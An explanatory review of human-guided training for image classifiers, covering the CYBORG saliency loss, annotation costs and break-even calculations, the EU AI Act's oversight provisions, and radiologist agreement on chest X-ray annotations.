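# The limits of human-guided training: annotation cost, sample requirements and remaining failures

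## What human-guided training is and why it is recommended

Human-guided training is a family of methods for training machine-learning models in which people supply some knowledge of how to solve the task as well as the correct answers. This knowledge usually takes the form of marks on the training examples. For example, a radiologist might outline the part of a scan that determined the diagnosis, or a reader might highlight the words that make a review hostile. Conventional training uses only the examples and their labels. Much of the research on human-guided training concerns image classifiers, in fields where new examples are hard to get or where future examples will not resemble current ones.

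*CYBORG* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier meant to distinguish photographs of real people from faces generated by software. The researchers showed 1,000 pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic, to 363 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person was asked to pick either the real face or the fake one, and then highlighted the regions behind the choice. The participants were not experts and chose correctly only about 69% of the time. The researchers kept only the highlights that went with correct answers, which left 1,821 training images, 919 real and 902 synthetic, each with the regions that people had highlighted when they chose correctly.

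Conventional training on those images would ignore the record. The network receives an image and outputs a probability for each class, real and synthetic. A loss function, usually cross-entropy, measures the error. For one image, the cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, and the cycle repeats over the whole set many times. The loss does not depend on where in the image the evidence lay. If all the synthetic faces had smoother backgrounds than the real ones, a network could reach a perfect score using the backgrounds alone.

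A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general, is called a shortcut. Training accuracy cannot show whether a network relies on one. When Boyd and colleagues trained the same network with and without the marks, both versions quickly reached 100% accuracy on the training images.

Shortcuts become harmful under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. Boyd and colleagues designed their test around such a shift, using 600,000 synthetic faces from six generators and 100,000 real photographs. They describe all six generators as withheld from training, but one of them, StyleGAN2, had also produced half of the synthetic faces that the annotators saw, so five is a fairer count of new generators.

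The researchers scored the models by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They also tested two existing detectors of deepfakes, videos in which someone has replaced one person's face with another's. The detectors scored 0.957 and 0.920 on deepfake test data, but 0.385 and 0.373 on the wholly synthetic faces, which is worse than guessing. Adding the human marks raised the AUC on the synthetic faces for all four network architectures they trained.

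### Human and model saliency maps

An annotation is anything a person adds to an example beyond its class label, such as a marked region, an eye-tracking record or highlighted words. Boyd and colleagues turned the annotations for each image into a human saliency map, which shows the regions people marked or looked at when deciding. They overlaid the marks of everyone who had judged the image correctly, weighted each person equally, smoothed the result and scaled it from 0, where nobody had marked anything, to 1.

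Comparing people with a network requires a similar map from the network. A model saliency map is a computed estimate of which regions of an input influenced the model's output. CYBORG uses the class activation map, or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of feature maps, small grids whose cells record how strongly some learned pattern is present at each place. To score a class, the network sums each feature map over the whole image, multiplies the sum by a weight that belongs to that class, and adds up the products. A CAM applies the same weights before the summing:

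model map = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_N f_N

Here f₁ to f_N are the feature maps and w₁ to w_N are the weights for the class. The cells of the map add up to the class score (leaving aside any constant), so a cell with a high value raised the score.

Boyd and colleagues preferred the CAM to newer methods because it needs only the forward pass that the network already makes, so it is practical to compute for every image in every training batch. However, the CAM is coarse. Crum, Boyd and colleagues (2023) note in *Teaching AI to Teach* that for DenseNet it is a grid of 7 × 7 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. The human map has to be shrunk to the same grid, so any finer boundary detail that an annotator drew is lost before the two maps are compared.

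### Where the guidance enters

*Taking Training Seriously* (Coglianese and Crum, 2024) sorts human-guided training methods by whether human knowledge enters through the training data, the model's architecture or the loss function.

Guidance through the data changes the pictures and leaves the network alone. Boyd, Bowyer and Czajka (2021), in *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning*, worked on iris scanners, which attackers try to fool with printed eyes or patterned contact lenses. They asked 150 people with no special training to classify iris images and to highlight at least five regions behind each decision. They then blurred the training images most heavily where the fewest people had marked. If ρ is the share of annotators who marked a spot and σ_max is the strongest blur allowed, the width of the blur at that spot is

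σ = (σ_max(1 − ρ))⁴ / σ_max³

which simplifies to σ_max(1 − ρ)⁴. An area that everyone marked stays sharp, and an area that nobody marked gets the full blur. The fourth power makes the rule generous to minorities. With five annotators and a maximum of 16, a single person's mark brings the blur down from 16 to about 6.6, and a second person's to about 2.1. The researchers chose blur over cutting the unmarked areas out because a cut leaves hard edges, and the network might learn the edges. Blur removes fine texture and keeps rough shape, though, so a shortcut that consists of broad patches of light and dark could survive it.

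In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) changed the network itself by adding a global-and-local attention module, GALA, that rescales a layer's activity. One branch of the module averages each feature map over the whole image and uses the averages to derive a weight for each feature, while the other computes a map of conspicuous places. The module combines the two into a mask with values between −1 and 1 and multiplies the layer's activity by it, which can leave a response unchanged, reduce it or flip its sign.

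The module itself contains no human knowledge. By default, it learns its mask from the class labels, like the rest of the network. The guidance comes from an additional loss that measures the distance between the mask and a set of human maps. Linsley and colleagues gathered those maps through an online game, ClickMe, in which 1,235 players painted the parts of an image that would help a computer partner recognise it. Coglianese and Crum classify GALA as an architectural method, which is only partly right because the guidance acts on the module's mask but comes from the loss. The approach also requires rebuilding the network, and the changes often suit only one architecture.

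A loss term can do the work without any special module, and CYBORG is an example.

### The CYBORG loss

The name stands for "ConveY Brain Oversight to Raise Generalization". The method adds to the usual cross-entropy a guidance loss, a penalty for mismatch between the model's saliency map and the human one. For one training example the total is

loss = (1 − α) · ‖human map − model map‖² − α · log p

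The values in both maps range from 0 to 1. The squared double bars mean subtracting one map from the other cell by cell, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. The letter p is again the probability the network gave to the correct class, and α sets the balance between the two terms. When α = 1, the map term is zero and training is conventional. Boyd and colleagues used α = 0.5.

For example, an image might be divided into four cells, with only the first marked by annotators, so the human map is (1, 0, 0, 0). Two networks both give the correct class a probability of 0.8, but one used the first two cells and the other used only the first.

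| | Model map | Squared difference | Map term | Label term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Second network | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11 | 0.11 |

On this image the two networks predict equally well, and conventional training would give them the same loss, −log 0.8 or about 0.22. Their losses under human-guided training differ only because of the second cell, so the optimiser will reduce that cell's influence on the first network even though the network's answer was right. The loss is 0.61 whether the cell holds a smooth background that only happens to go with synthetic faces or real evidence that the annotators overlooked, so the network may lose either a shortcut or something useful.

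The penalty in this example is also heavy, because one stray cell raises the loss as much as changing a fairly confident right answer to a wrong one. A network with a perfectly matching map that gave the correct class a probability of only 0.29, which is a wrong answer with two classes, would also have a loss of 0.61.

The strength of the penalty in practice depends on whether the squared differences are summed or averaged. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2024) describes the penalty in the original work as a mean squared error, which divides the sum of squares by the number of cells. Averaging would reduce the first network's loss from 0.61 to 0.24, and on a 7 × 7 grid it divides the map term by 49. The value α = 0.5 alone therefore doesn't show how strongly the human marks steered the training. Rather than keep α at 0.5, Boyd and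 colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 1 in the 2024 work, along with several other ways of comparing two maps, on faces, irises and chest X-rays. The values they selected ranged from 0.25 to 0.85, depending on the network and the task.

### The argument for using it in high-stakes systems

Coglianese is a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Crum is a computer scientist at Notre Dame, where CYBORG originated, and has published with its inventors, so he is recommending a line of work he is part of. Their argument starts from how AI is being regulated. They read the European Union's AI Act, a 2023 American executive order (which President Trump revoked in 2025) and two standards from the International Organization for Standardization as all following a management-based approach. Under that approach, the regulator requires a firm to identify its own risks, adopt measures against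 them and check that the measures work, without prescribing a technique.

Coglianese and Crum then argue that this duty should apply to training. Nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows, so they see training as arguably the only time when people can influence what it learns. Where a mistake could cost a life, as with software that helps doctors classify cancers, they consider it irresponsible to let patterns in the data alone determine how the model solves the task, even if the model is tested and monitored afterwards.

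They also see practical benefits in human guidance. When a system acts without human involvement, training is the main stage where human attention can still be used. If a person makes the final decision, a model whose saliency map resembles that person's reading of the image may be easier to work with. They speculate that documenting the guidance could speed up regulatory approval, much as the American fast track does for urgently needed drugs.

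This argument has a gap because management-based regulation, unlike other kinds, leaves the choice of method to the firm. A firm could meet such a duty through careful data selection, good records and rigorous testing, without collecting any human annotations. The regulatory trend therefore makes guided training one acceptable option, but experiments are needed to show whether it is better than the alternatives. On that question, Coglianese and Crum cite other people's results and add none of their own.

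They acknowledge several limits. Each training sample needs paid human input, and developers who find this too expensive may cut corners. If cost keeps the annotated set small, the lack of data could severely impair the model. The model also learns the expert's errors, and it may then be hard to tell whether a wrong output came from the expert or the model. The expert's ability may also limit what the model can achieve. Finally, many guided methods rely on saliency maps, and researchers dispute how faithfully these maps reflect the model's actual workings.

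### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Coglianese and Crum's most direct legal support was Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. They used a draft available in late 2023, which allowed for oversight measures that the provider had "identified and built, when technically feasible, into the high-risk AI system" before putting it on the market. They inferred from the word "built" that the law invites human oversight inside the model itself, and hence in its training.

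The adopted text does not support that inference. The phrase is still in paragraph 3(a) of the consolidated version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. But under paragraph 1, the purpose of the measures is to ensure that people can oversee systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Under paragraph 4, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and halt the system. A stop button is a built-in measure in this sense. Paragraph 3 also lets a provider omit built-in measures if measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) are enough for the risk.

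Article 14 requires human oversight of the system in use, not human guidance in training. A provider might choose guided training, arguing that it makes a model's output easier to interpret and so helps with one item on the article's list. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats the oversight duty as a matter of what the overseeing staff know and notice, and finds no settled standard for when their oversight counts as effective.

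Article 10 of the Act sets a mandatory standard for the statistical properties of training data, as Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out in *Leashes, not guardrails*. A provider can meet that standard without asking anybody to mark an image. Coglianese and Crum also propose that regulators require human oversight at every stage from training to testing, which Article 14 does not yet do.

Article 14 also does not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed its application without changing its wording. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among these systems. The article will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI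 in products that already fall under the European safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A system that is on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

No law requires annotation, so the decision to commission it depends on four practical questions. How much will the annotations cost, given who has to make them and how long each one takes? How many are enough? Do they improve the model, compared with the same training without them? Which failures will remain in a model trained with them?

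## Choosing what experts mark and working out the cost

The price of an annotation depends mostly on how long it takes and who has to make it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a labelling service called Ground Truth that passes tasks to workers on Mechanical Turk, and its prices are a convenient starting point. AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice* lists the amounts a customer can offer each worker per task. AWS advises customers to offer more for longer tasks, so the list is also a rough guide to time. AWS's *Enhanced data labeling* gives the default number of workers who see each image.

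| Task | Lowest price per worker | Default number of workers | Total pay per image | Time allowed at $12 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class label | 1.2 cents | 3 | 3.6 cents | 3.6 seconds |
| Bounding box | 3.6 cents | 5 | 18 cents | 10.8 seconds |
| Pixel mask | 84 cents | 3 | $2.52 | 4.2 minutes |

The last column is a calculation of how fast a worker would have to be to earn $12 an hour at the lowest price, not a measurement of actual working speed. Careful work will probably cost more than these minimums.

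### The forms of annotation

A bounding box is a rectangle that the annotator draws around something in the image. Drawing one takes seconds and needs only a mouse. The box gives the model a rough position and size, but it also includes any background in its corners. The choice of what to box matters more than a neat fit. A box around a whole bird separates the bird from the sky, but it does not help a model distinguish two similar species. A box around the beak might, but someone has to know that the species differ there.

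An annotator makes a pixel mask by tracing an outline, which marks every pixel as inside or outside. The lowest price for a mask is 23 times that of a box. The extra money is worth paying when the exact boundary matters, such as when measuring a tumour. It is probably wasted on a classifier trained with the CYBORG loss on DenseNet, because the 7 × 7 grid is too coarse to keep the outline.

In freehand marking, the method used for CYBORG, annotators paint over whatever decided their answer, in any shape and in as many places as they need. AWS has no separate price for this. It would be a custom task, and AWS lists prices for those from 1.2 cents to $1.20, so the buyer has to time a trial round to estimate the cost. Freehand marks record what annotators believe they used, and people may find it hard to mark a general impression, such as a face that looks slightly asymmetrical.

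Eye tracking records where people look while they work, so researchers don't have to ask them. For the chest X-rays in their later study, Boyd and colleagues used the gaze of five radiologists, recorded while they dictated their reports. To make a saliency map, they dropped every fixation (a pause of the gaze) shorter than 150 milliseconds, reasoning that people need at least that long to process what they see. They then placed a blurred spot on each remaining fixation and added the spots together, giving longer fixations more weight. The blur had a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle, which is about a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away, so the map cannot pick out very small features.

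Boyd and colleagues count the radiologists' extra effort as zero, because the tracker ran during routine report writing. If that holds in practice, gaze is the cheapest thing to collect from a specialist once the tracker and software are paid for. But the dataset also contains ellipses around abnormalities and boxes around the heart and lungs, which are not part of a routine report, so collecting the full dataset did take extra work. Gaze is also harder to interpret than a deliberate mark, because radiologists look at healthy areas to rule out disease, and the gaze map includes those areas too.

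Crum and colleagues list reaction times among the kinds of human information that researchers have used in training. Recording them requires only a timer in the labelling software. A slow answer suggests a hard example, and the training can take that difficulty into account. But a reaction time doesn't show where the evidence is, so it cannot teach a model to avoid relying on the background. Reaction times are also easily distorted, since a slow answer may only mean that the annotator was interrupted.

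A rationale, the text equivalent of a freehand mark, is the words that an annotator highlights as the reason for a label. Highlighting requires only a text editor, and the annotator has already read the passage to label it. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko proposed the idea in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), before most of the work on images, with film reviews as the test case. They suggested that an annotator's time might sometimes be better spent highlighting the evidence in a review than labelling more reviews. If highlighting doubles the time per review, for instance, it has to at least halve the number of reviews needed to justify the extra time.

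Boyd, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024) state in *Increasing Interpretability of Neural Networks By Approximating Human Visual Saliency* that labelling images alone is significantly quicker than labelling them with detailed marks. They add that collecting the marks may require special equipment and subject expertise, and is sometimes infeasible.

### Collecting the CYBORG face marks

For the CYBORG face data, Boyd and colleagues collected 10,750 annotations of 1,000 pairs of faces from 363 non-expert workers. Each worker handled about 30 pairs on average, highlighting parts of only the face they had chosen in each pair.

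The researchers discarded the annotations from wrong answers, which had presumably highlighted misleading evidence. These made up about 31% of the total, or roughly 3,300. But 1,821 of the 2,000 faces in the pairs still had at least one usable annotation, and these faces averaged about four each. Collecting several annotations per face therefore kept most of the faces in the training set, although it also multiplied the cost.

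The researchers already knew which faces were synthetic, so this filter was free and they paid workers only for the marks. But a worker guessing between two faces is right half the time, so some of the marks that passed the filter must have come from lucky guesses.

Marking may also have improved the answers. In an earlier experiment by Shen and colleagues, people judged such pairs without marking anything and did no better than chance. Boyd and colleagues repeated it with marking, and accuracy rose to 69.2%. They attribute the difference to the marking, which also made people spend more time on each pair. Differences between the two groups of participants could explain part of the improvement. If the effect is real, a buyer who needs both labels and marks gets better labels at no extra cost.

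### A cost formula

The cost of N usable annotated images is

total = F + N · (k·t·w + q·r·v + f) / y

F is the fixed cost of writing instructions, training annotators, running trial rounds and buying tools such as an eye tracker. The first term in the brackets is annotator time, where k people each spend t hours on an image at an hourly rate of w. The second is review, where a checker paid v an hour spends r hours on a fraction q of the images. The letter f is any platform fee per image. The fraction of images that end up with a usable annotation is y, and dividing by y accounts for discarded work. For crowd workers paid by the task, the price per task replaces t·w.

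A usable image can cost several times the listed price of one annotation. Suppose a buyer repeated the CYBORG face collection at AWS's lowest price for a box, 3.6 cents. The collection had about 5.4 annotations per face, and 91% of the faces remained usable. The annotators' pay alone would be 5.4 × 3.6 / 0.91, or about 21 cents per usable image, nearly six times the price of one box.

Platform fees also matter when the work is this cheap. In slides from July 2019, AWS (2019) gave a fee of 8 cents per object on top of the workers' pay, with a lower rate above 50,000 objects. AWS's *Annotate data for less with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* gives an example with 1,000 photographs of birds, in which human-drawn boxes cost 26 cents a photograph. That equals the 8-cent fee plus 3.6 cents for each of five workers. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI pricing* still lists separate charges for each object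 and each worker's review.

Using one's own staff may not avoid the fee. According to an AWS guide to writing instructions for annotators, AWS charged 8 cents per example for private jobs too. The guide recommends that customers annotate some of their own data first, turn the results into examples, run a small public job to test the instructions, and repeat until the results are satisfactory. This preparation belongs in F because it costs about the same whether the final job covers 200 images or 20,000. It therefore makes up a larger share of the cost of small projects.

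### When marks cost less than more labels

Marks can save money if they reduce the number of images a model needs. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, a workshop paper from the National University of Singapore, Tao and Shokri (2025) argue that they do. They put the cost of a label at 1.2 cents and that of a box at 3.6 cents, and report that their method needs between a third and a tenth as many images as training on labels alone.

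Whether this pays depends on how large the reduction is. Let l be the cost of labelling an image, m the additional cost of marking it, and a the cost of acquiring it in the first place. Guided training is cheaper when it cuts the number of images by a factor of more than

(a + l + m) / (a + l) = 1 + m / (a + l)

If the images are free, a label costs 1.2 cents and the marks that explain it cost 3.6 cents, so an annotated image costs 4.8 cents, four times as much as a labelled one. A project that needs 3,000 labelled images would spend $36. If the marks cut the number of images needed 3-fold, the project needs 1,000 annotated images, which cost $48, more than labels alone. If they cut it 10-fold, it needs 300, which cost $14.40. Tao and Shokri conclude that buying both labels and explanations is more cost-efficient than collecting more data, but at their own prices this is true only if the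 explanations cut the number of images needed by more than 4-fold.

Acquisition costs strengthen the case for marks, because a project that needs fewer images also has fewer to acquire. If each image costs 2.4 cents to obtain, a labelled image costs 3.6 cents in total and an annotated one 7.2 cents, and the break-even point falls to a 2-fold cut. The 3-fold cut now saves money, with a total cost of $72 instead of $108.

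The answer also depends on whether the 3.6 cents for a box already includes the label. Tao and Shokri treat the box and the label as separate purchases. However, 3.6 cents is AWS's lowest price for a whole task called "Classify image objects using a bounding box". AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth Now Supports Multi-Category Bounding Boxes* (2019) describes workers boxing pedestrians and cars in the same image, so each box carries a category. A worker could draw a box around a beak and assign it to a species in a single task. In that case an annotated image costs 3.6 cents and the break-even is 3-fold.

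Both versions assume one worker per image and no fee. The default numbers of workers and the 2019 fee change the ratio again.

| Assumption | Labelled image | Annotated image | Break-even cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, label and box bought separately | 1.2 cents | 4.8 cents | 4.0-fold |
| The same, plus 2.4 cents to acquire the image | 3.6 cents | 7.2 cents | 2.0-fold |
| One worker, label included in the box | 1.2 cents | 3.6 cents | 3.0-fold |
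| Default workers and fee, two separate jobs | 11.6 cents | 37.6 cents | 3.2-fold |
| Default workers and fee, label included | 11.6 cents | 26 cents | 2.2-fold |

A 3-fold cut could therefore save money, lose money or break even, depending on details of the order unrelated to machine learning. Asking for the label and the mark in one task makes sense wherever possible.

### The evidence for a 3- to 10-fold cut

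Unlike CYBORG's, Tao and Shokri's training method alternates between two steps. In the first, the network trains on the labels as usual. In the second, the researchers blank out everything outside the marked region and run the masked image through the network's convolutional layers. A small additional layer then learns to convert the full image's features into something close to the masked image's features, so the final classifier receives mostly the evidence that the annotator marked. Only the additional layer changes in this step. The researchers kept the steps separate because they believe that a combined loss, like CYBORG's, can pull the weights in conflicting directions.

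They tested the method on three tasks with two classes each. Two tasks used simple computer drawings, one of triangles pointing up or down and the other of cartoon foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones. The third used photographs of two bird species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, that differ mainly in beak size. The 3- to 10-fold figure comes from the computer drawings. The table pairs training sets that led to similar accuracy and prices them at 1.2 cents per labelled image and 4.8 cents per annotated one.

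| Task | Labels only | Accuracy | Cost | Labels and marks | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox or cat | 500 images | 0.754 | $6.00 | 50 images | 0.750 | $2.40 |
| Fox or cat | 1,000 images | 0.837 | $12.00 | 300 images | 0.848 | $14.40 |
| Fox or cat | 1,500 images | 0.881 | $18.00 | 500 images | 0.874 | $24.00 |
| Triangles | 50 images | 0.726 | $0.60 | 10 images | 0.732 | $0.48 |
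| Triangles | 500 images | 0.863 | $6.00 | 100 images | 0.874 | $4.80 |

On the foxes and cats, the 10-fold cut appears only at about 75% accuracy, on a task where guessing gives 50% and a person would make no mistakes. At 87% or 88%, the cut is 3-fold and the marks cost more than they save. The results for triangles are more favourable, with a 5-fold cut at both accuracy levels. These ratios are all rough because the accuracy of models trained on labels alone varied widely. With 100 triangles, 30 such models had an average accuracy of 0.687, lower than with 50 triangles, and a standard deviation of 0.175.

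The largest saving in the table is also only $3.60, less than the cost of ten minutes spent writing the instructions. The calculation shows how the ratio works, but a real project would have to be much larger before the ratio mattered more than the fixed cost.

The bird photographs are closer to a real application. Guided models trained on 30 photographs reached an accuracy of 0.777, while models trained on labels alone reached 0.684 with 60. This suggests that guidance cuts the number of real images needed by more than half, which would be enough to break even if each photograph cost at least 2.4 cents to acquire.

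The cut depends on the training method as well as the marks. Tao and Shokri used the same marks with an older method that penalises the network's gradients outside the marked region. With 50 triangles it reached 0.649, against 0.726 for labels alone. It did better than labels alone on the birds, but for the triangles the buyer would have paid for marks and got a worse model. Tao and Shokri ran this comparison themselves, and someone who favours the older method might have tuned it to do better.

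Marking only some of the images lowers the break-even point. Tao and Shokri marked only the rare class in training sets where it made up 10% of the images. The average cost per image is then 1.2 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 1.56 cents, so marking breaks even if it cuts the number of images needed by a factor of only 1.3. The gain in accuracy varied between tests. When models trained on 500 foxes and cats were tested on plain triangles and circles, which follow the same rule, accuracy was 0.731 with labels alone, 0.790 with marks on the rare class and 0.811 with marks on every image. In the equivalent test for 50 triangles, marking the rare class raised accuracy only from 0.573 to 0.618, while marking every image raised it to 0.799.

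For tasks like detecting synthetic faces, a generator produces images that are almost free and come with a known label. Both a and l in the formula are then close to zero, so the break-even cut has no practical limit, and buying marks to save on labelling is not worthwhile. Marks are worth buying for such a task only if they add something more images would not. Boyd and colleagues argue that they do, because additional faces from the same generators bring little new information about future ones.

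### Why crowd prices do not carry over to specialists

The most obvious difference is pay. AWS's price list covers the public crowd, and companies that supply other annotators through AWS set their own prices. Some material also cannot go to the crowd. AWS requires Mechanical Turk customers to declare that their data contains no personally identifiable information, and the job fails without the declaration. A hospital would have to remove any identifying information from its scans before sending them to the crowd, which adds to the cost.

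Repeat annotation is much harder to afford when experts do the marking. Five crowd workers cost 18 cents per box, but five radiologists cost five times as much per scan as one. The chest X-ray data that Boyd and colleagues used contains 3,032 labelled samples, and all five radiologists labelled only 109 of them, to measure how well they agreed. In the other samples, one reader's mistake is less likely to be outvoted.

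Medical marks are also harder to check. The CYBORG researchers could discard bad marks automatically because they knew the right answers. In medicine, the specialist's reading is often the best answer available, so checking it means paying a second specialist or waiting for a biopsy or some other test.

A high hourly rate, however, does not by itself make marks less cost-effective than labels. If the same person does both and the images cost nothing to acquire, the rate cancels out and the break-even depends only on the times. Suppose a radiologist needs 90 seconds to decide on a label and another 30 seconds to circle the reason. An annotated scan then takes 120 seconds instead of 90, so marks break even if they cut the number of scans needed by a factor of 1.33. If the radiologist instead spends ten minutes tracing an exact outline, the break-even factor rises to 7.7. The crowd ratio of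 four comes from tasks where the label takes almost no thought. Specialists take longer to label, so quick marks add relatively little to the cost, but pixel masks can still be very expensive.

If the radiologist costs $150 an hour, the two minutes cost $5 per scan. A colleague rereads one scan in five, which adds $1 on average, and one scan in ten proves unusable, which raises the cost to $6.67 per usable scan. For 2,000 scans, with $5,000 for training, instructions and software, the formula gives about $18,300, or roughly $9 a scan. These inputs are assumptions, and a buyer should replace them with times from a pilot. The buyer should measure the minutes per scan first, because almost everything except the fixed cost scales with them.

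Sometimes an expert's knowledge can be written as an instruction. Tao and Shokri learned from a birdwatching website that blue grosbeaks have bigger, heavier beaks than indigo buntings. Given that rule, any crowd worker can draw a box around a beak, and the expert's time becomes a fixed cost rather than a cost per image. This works when the expert can state the rule and a beginner can find the feature. It is less likely to work for a faint shadow on an X-ray, because finding the shadow itself takes expertise.

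## Expert disagreement and error in the annotations

Specialists who all see a shadow on an X-ray may still disagree about what it is and where it ends. A buyer can measure this disagreement before training begins by having two or more specialists annotate the same images independently. Repeat annotation is expensive, but the set of shared images can be small.

Many projects don't report how well their annotators agreed. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) examined papers that trained classifiers on Twitter posts. Of the 74 that collected their own labels, only half stated that more than one person had labelled the same posts, and 26 reported how well those people agreed. It is worth asking for the agreement figure before buying an existing dataset.

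### Measuring agreement

For labels, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which the two readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Suppose two radiologists read 100 scans and each calls 10 abnormal, but they have only 5 of those in common, so they agree on 90 scans. Then p_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. If each had called half the scans abnormal, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Kappa can therefore be low for a rare finding even when the readers seldom disagree.

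*An Accurate and Explainable Deep Learning System Improves Interobserver Agreement* (2022) uses the conventional bands for kappa, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to groups of annotators. The result also depends on how "uncertain" answers are counted, and *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) calculates kappa under three different rules for this. A buyer should choose a rule before seeing the data.

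The usual measure of agreement between marked regions is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both annotators marked divided by the area that either marked. If two 100-pixel marks share 50 pixels, together they cover 150, so the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. A tight outline of 50 pixels inside a loose one of 100 scores only 0.5, although the two annotators agree on the location.

In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026), a human reader met the threshold for seven of eight findings by IoU, but for only four when the overlap was divided by the area of the reader's own mark. That comparison excludes 40 cases that only one side had marked. Omitting such cases makes agreement look better, so a buyer of annotations needs the figure for agreement on labels as well as the IoU.

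### How well radiologists agree

*REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the readings that came with the X-rays in Boyd and colleagues' later study. Five specialist chest radiologists drew an ellipse around each abnormality they found. All five read the same 59 X-rays in a first round and the same 50 in a second. The table gives the second-round results for the more common findings.

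| Finding | Label agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Region agreement (IoU) | X-rays used for IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural abnormality (lining of the lung) | 0.67 | 0.27 | 18 |
| Enlarged heart outline | 0.55 | 0.75 | 20 |
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or tissue) | 0.50 | 0.37 | 17 |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.25 | 0.37 | 19 |
| Ground-glass opacity (hazy area) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 16 |
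| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.10 | 0.36 | 11 |

Of all the findings, the radiologists agreed most on whether the lining of the lung was abnormal, but least on where the abnormality was. An ellipse probably fits a thin, curved lining badly. The heart has a clear outline, so they agreed on its location even when they disagreed about whether it was enlarged. Label agreement is therefore a poor predictor of region agreement, the kind that matters for the guidance loss. The IoU figures include only X-rays where at least two radiologists considered the finding at least possible.

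Between the rounds, the radiologists discussed the five cases that had lowered agreement most, simplified the list of labels and received written instructions. Kappa then rose from 0.36 to 0.50 for consolidation but fell from 0.34 to 0.25 for atelectasis. The two rounds used different X-rays, so the instructions may have helped more than these changes suggest, but the radiologists clearly still disagreed after one meeting.

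Other studies report higher agreement, partly because they use easier measures. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.809 for hiatal hernia and 0.484 for airspace opacity, but it compares each radiologist with a majority that includes their own vote. *GazeXPErT* (2026) reports 74% agreement between two sets of marks on cancer scans, but it counts any overlap as a match.

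### How an expert's mistake reaches the model

A wrong mark from an expert can make the CYBORG loss favour a network that misclassifies the image. Suppose that in the four-cell image used earlier, the real evidence is in the second cell but the expert marked the first. One network uses the second cell and gives the correct class a probability of 0.8. Its map differs from the expert's in two cells, so with α = 0.5 and summed differences its loss is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 1.11. Another network uses the marked cell and gives the correct class a probability of only 0.4, which is a wrong answer when there are two classes. Its map matches the expert's, so its loss is only 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46, and the optimiser will move the weights towards this network.

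An error in annotating one image also affects how the model handles others, because the same weights process every image. Boyd and colleagues found that their guided models concentrated on similar regions in test images, where the models had no marks to follow. A radiologist's errors can therefore lead the model to make similar errors on similar scans, as Coglianese and Crum warn.

Such an error is hard to trace. If a finished model misses a tumour and its saliency map highlights a rib, the expert may have marked ribs in similar training scans, or the network may have found a shortcut there by itself. Training adds the label term and the map term before each update, so the final weights don't show which one caused the error. The best available check is to retrain the network several times without the marks. If those versions get the case right, the marks are the likely cause. This check fails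 when the same expert also supplied a wrong label, because that label remains in the training data.

### Random error, shared bias and reasons without a location

Random error includes slips of the mouse and moments of inattention. Suppose each annotator has a 20% chance of wrongly marking a given cell, independently of the others. The expected value of that cell in the average map is 0.2 regardless of the number of annotators, but the standard deviation falls from 0.4 with one annotator to 0.18 with five. Averaging replaces an occasional large mistake with a faint, even background. A buyer can measure this kind of error directly by having the same person mark an image twice, as in *Interactive user interface based on Convolutional Auto-encoders for annotating CT-scans* (2019), where the first and fourth stacks of images were identical.

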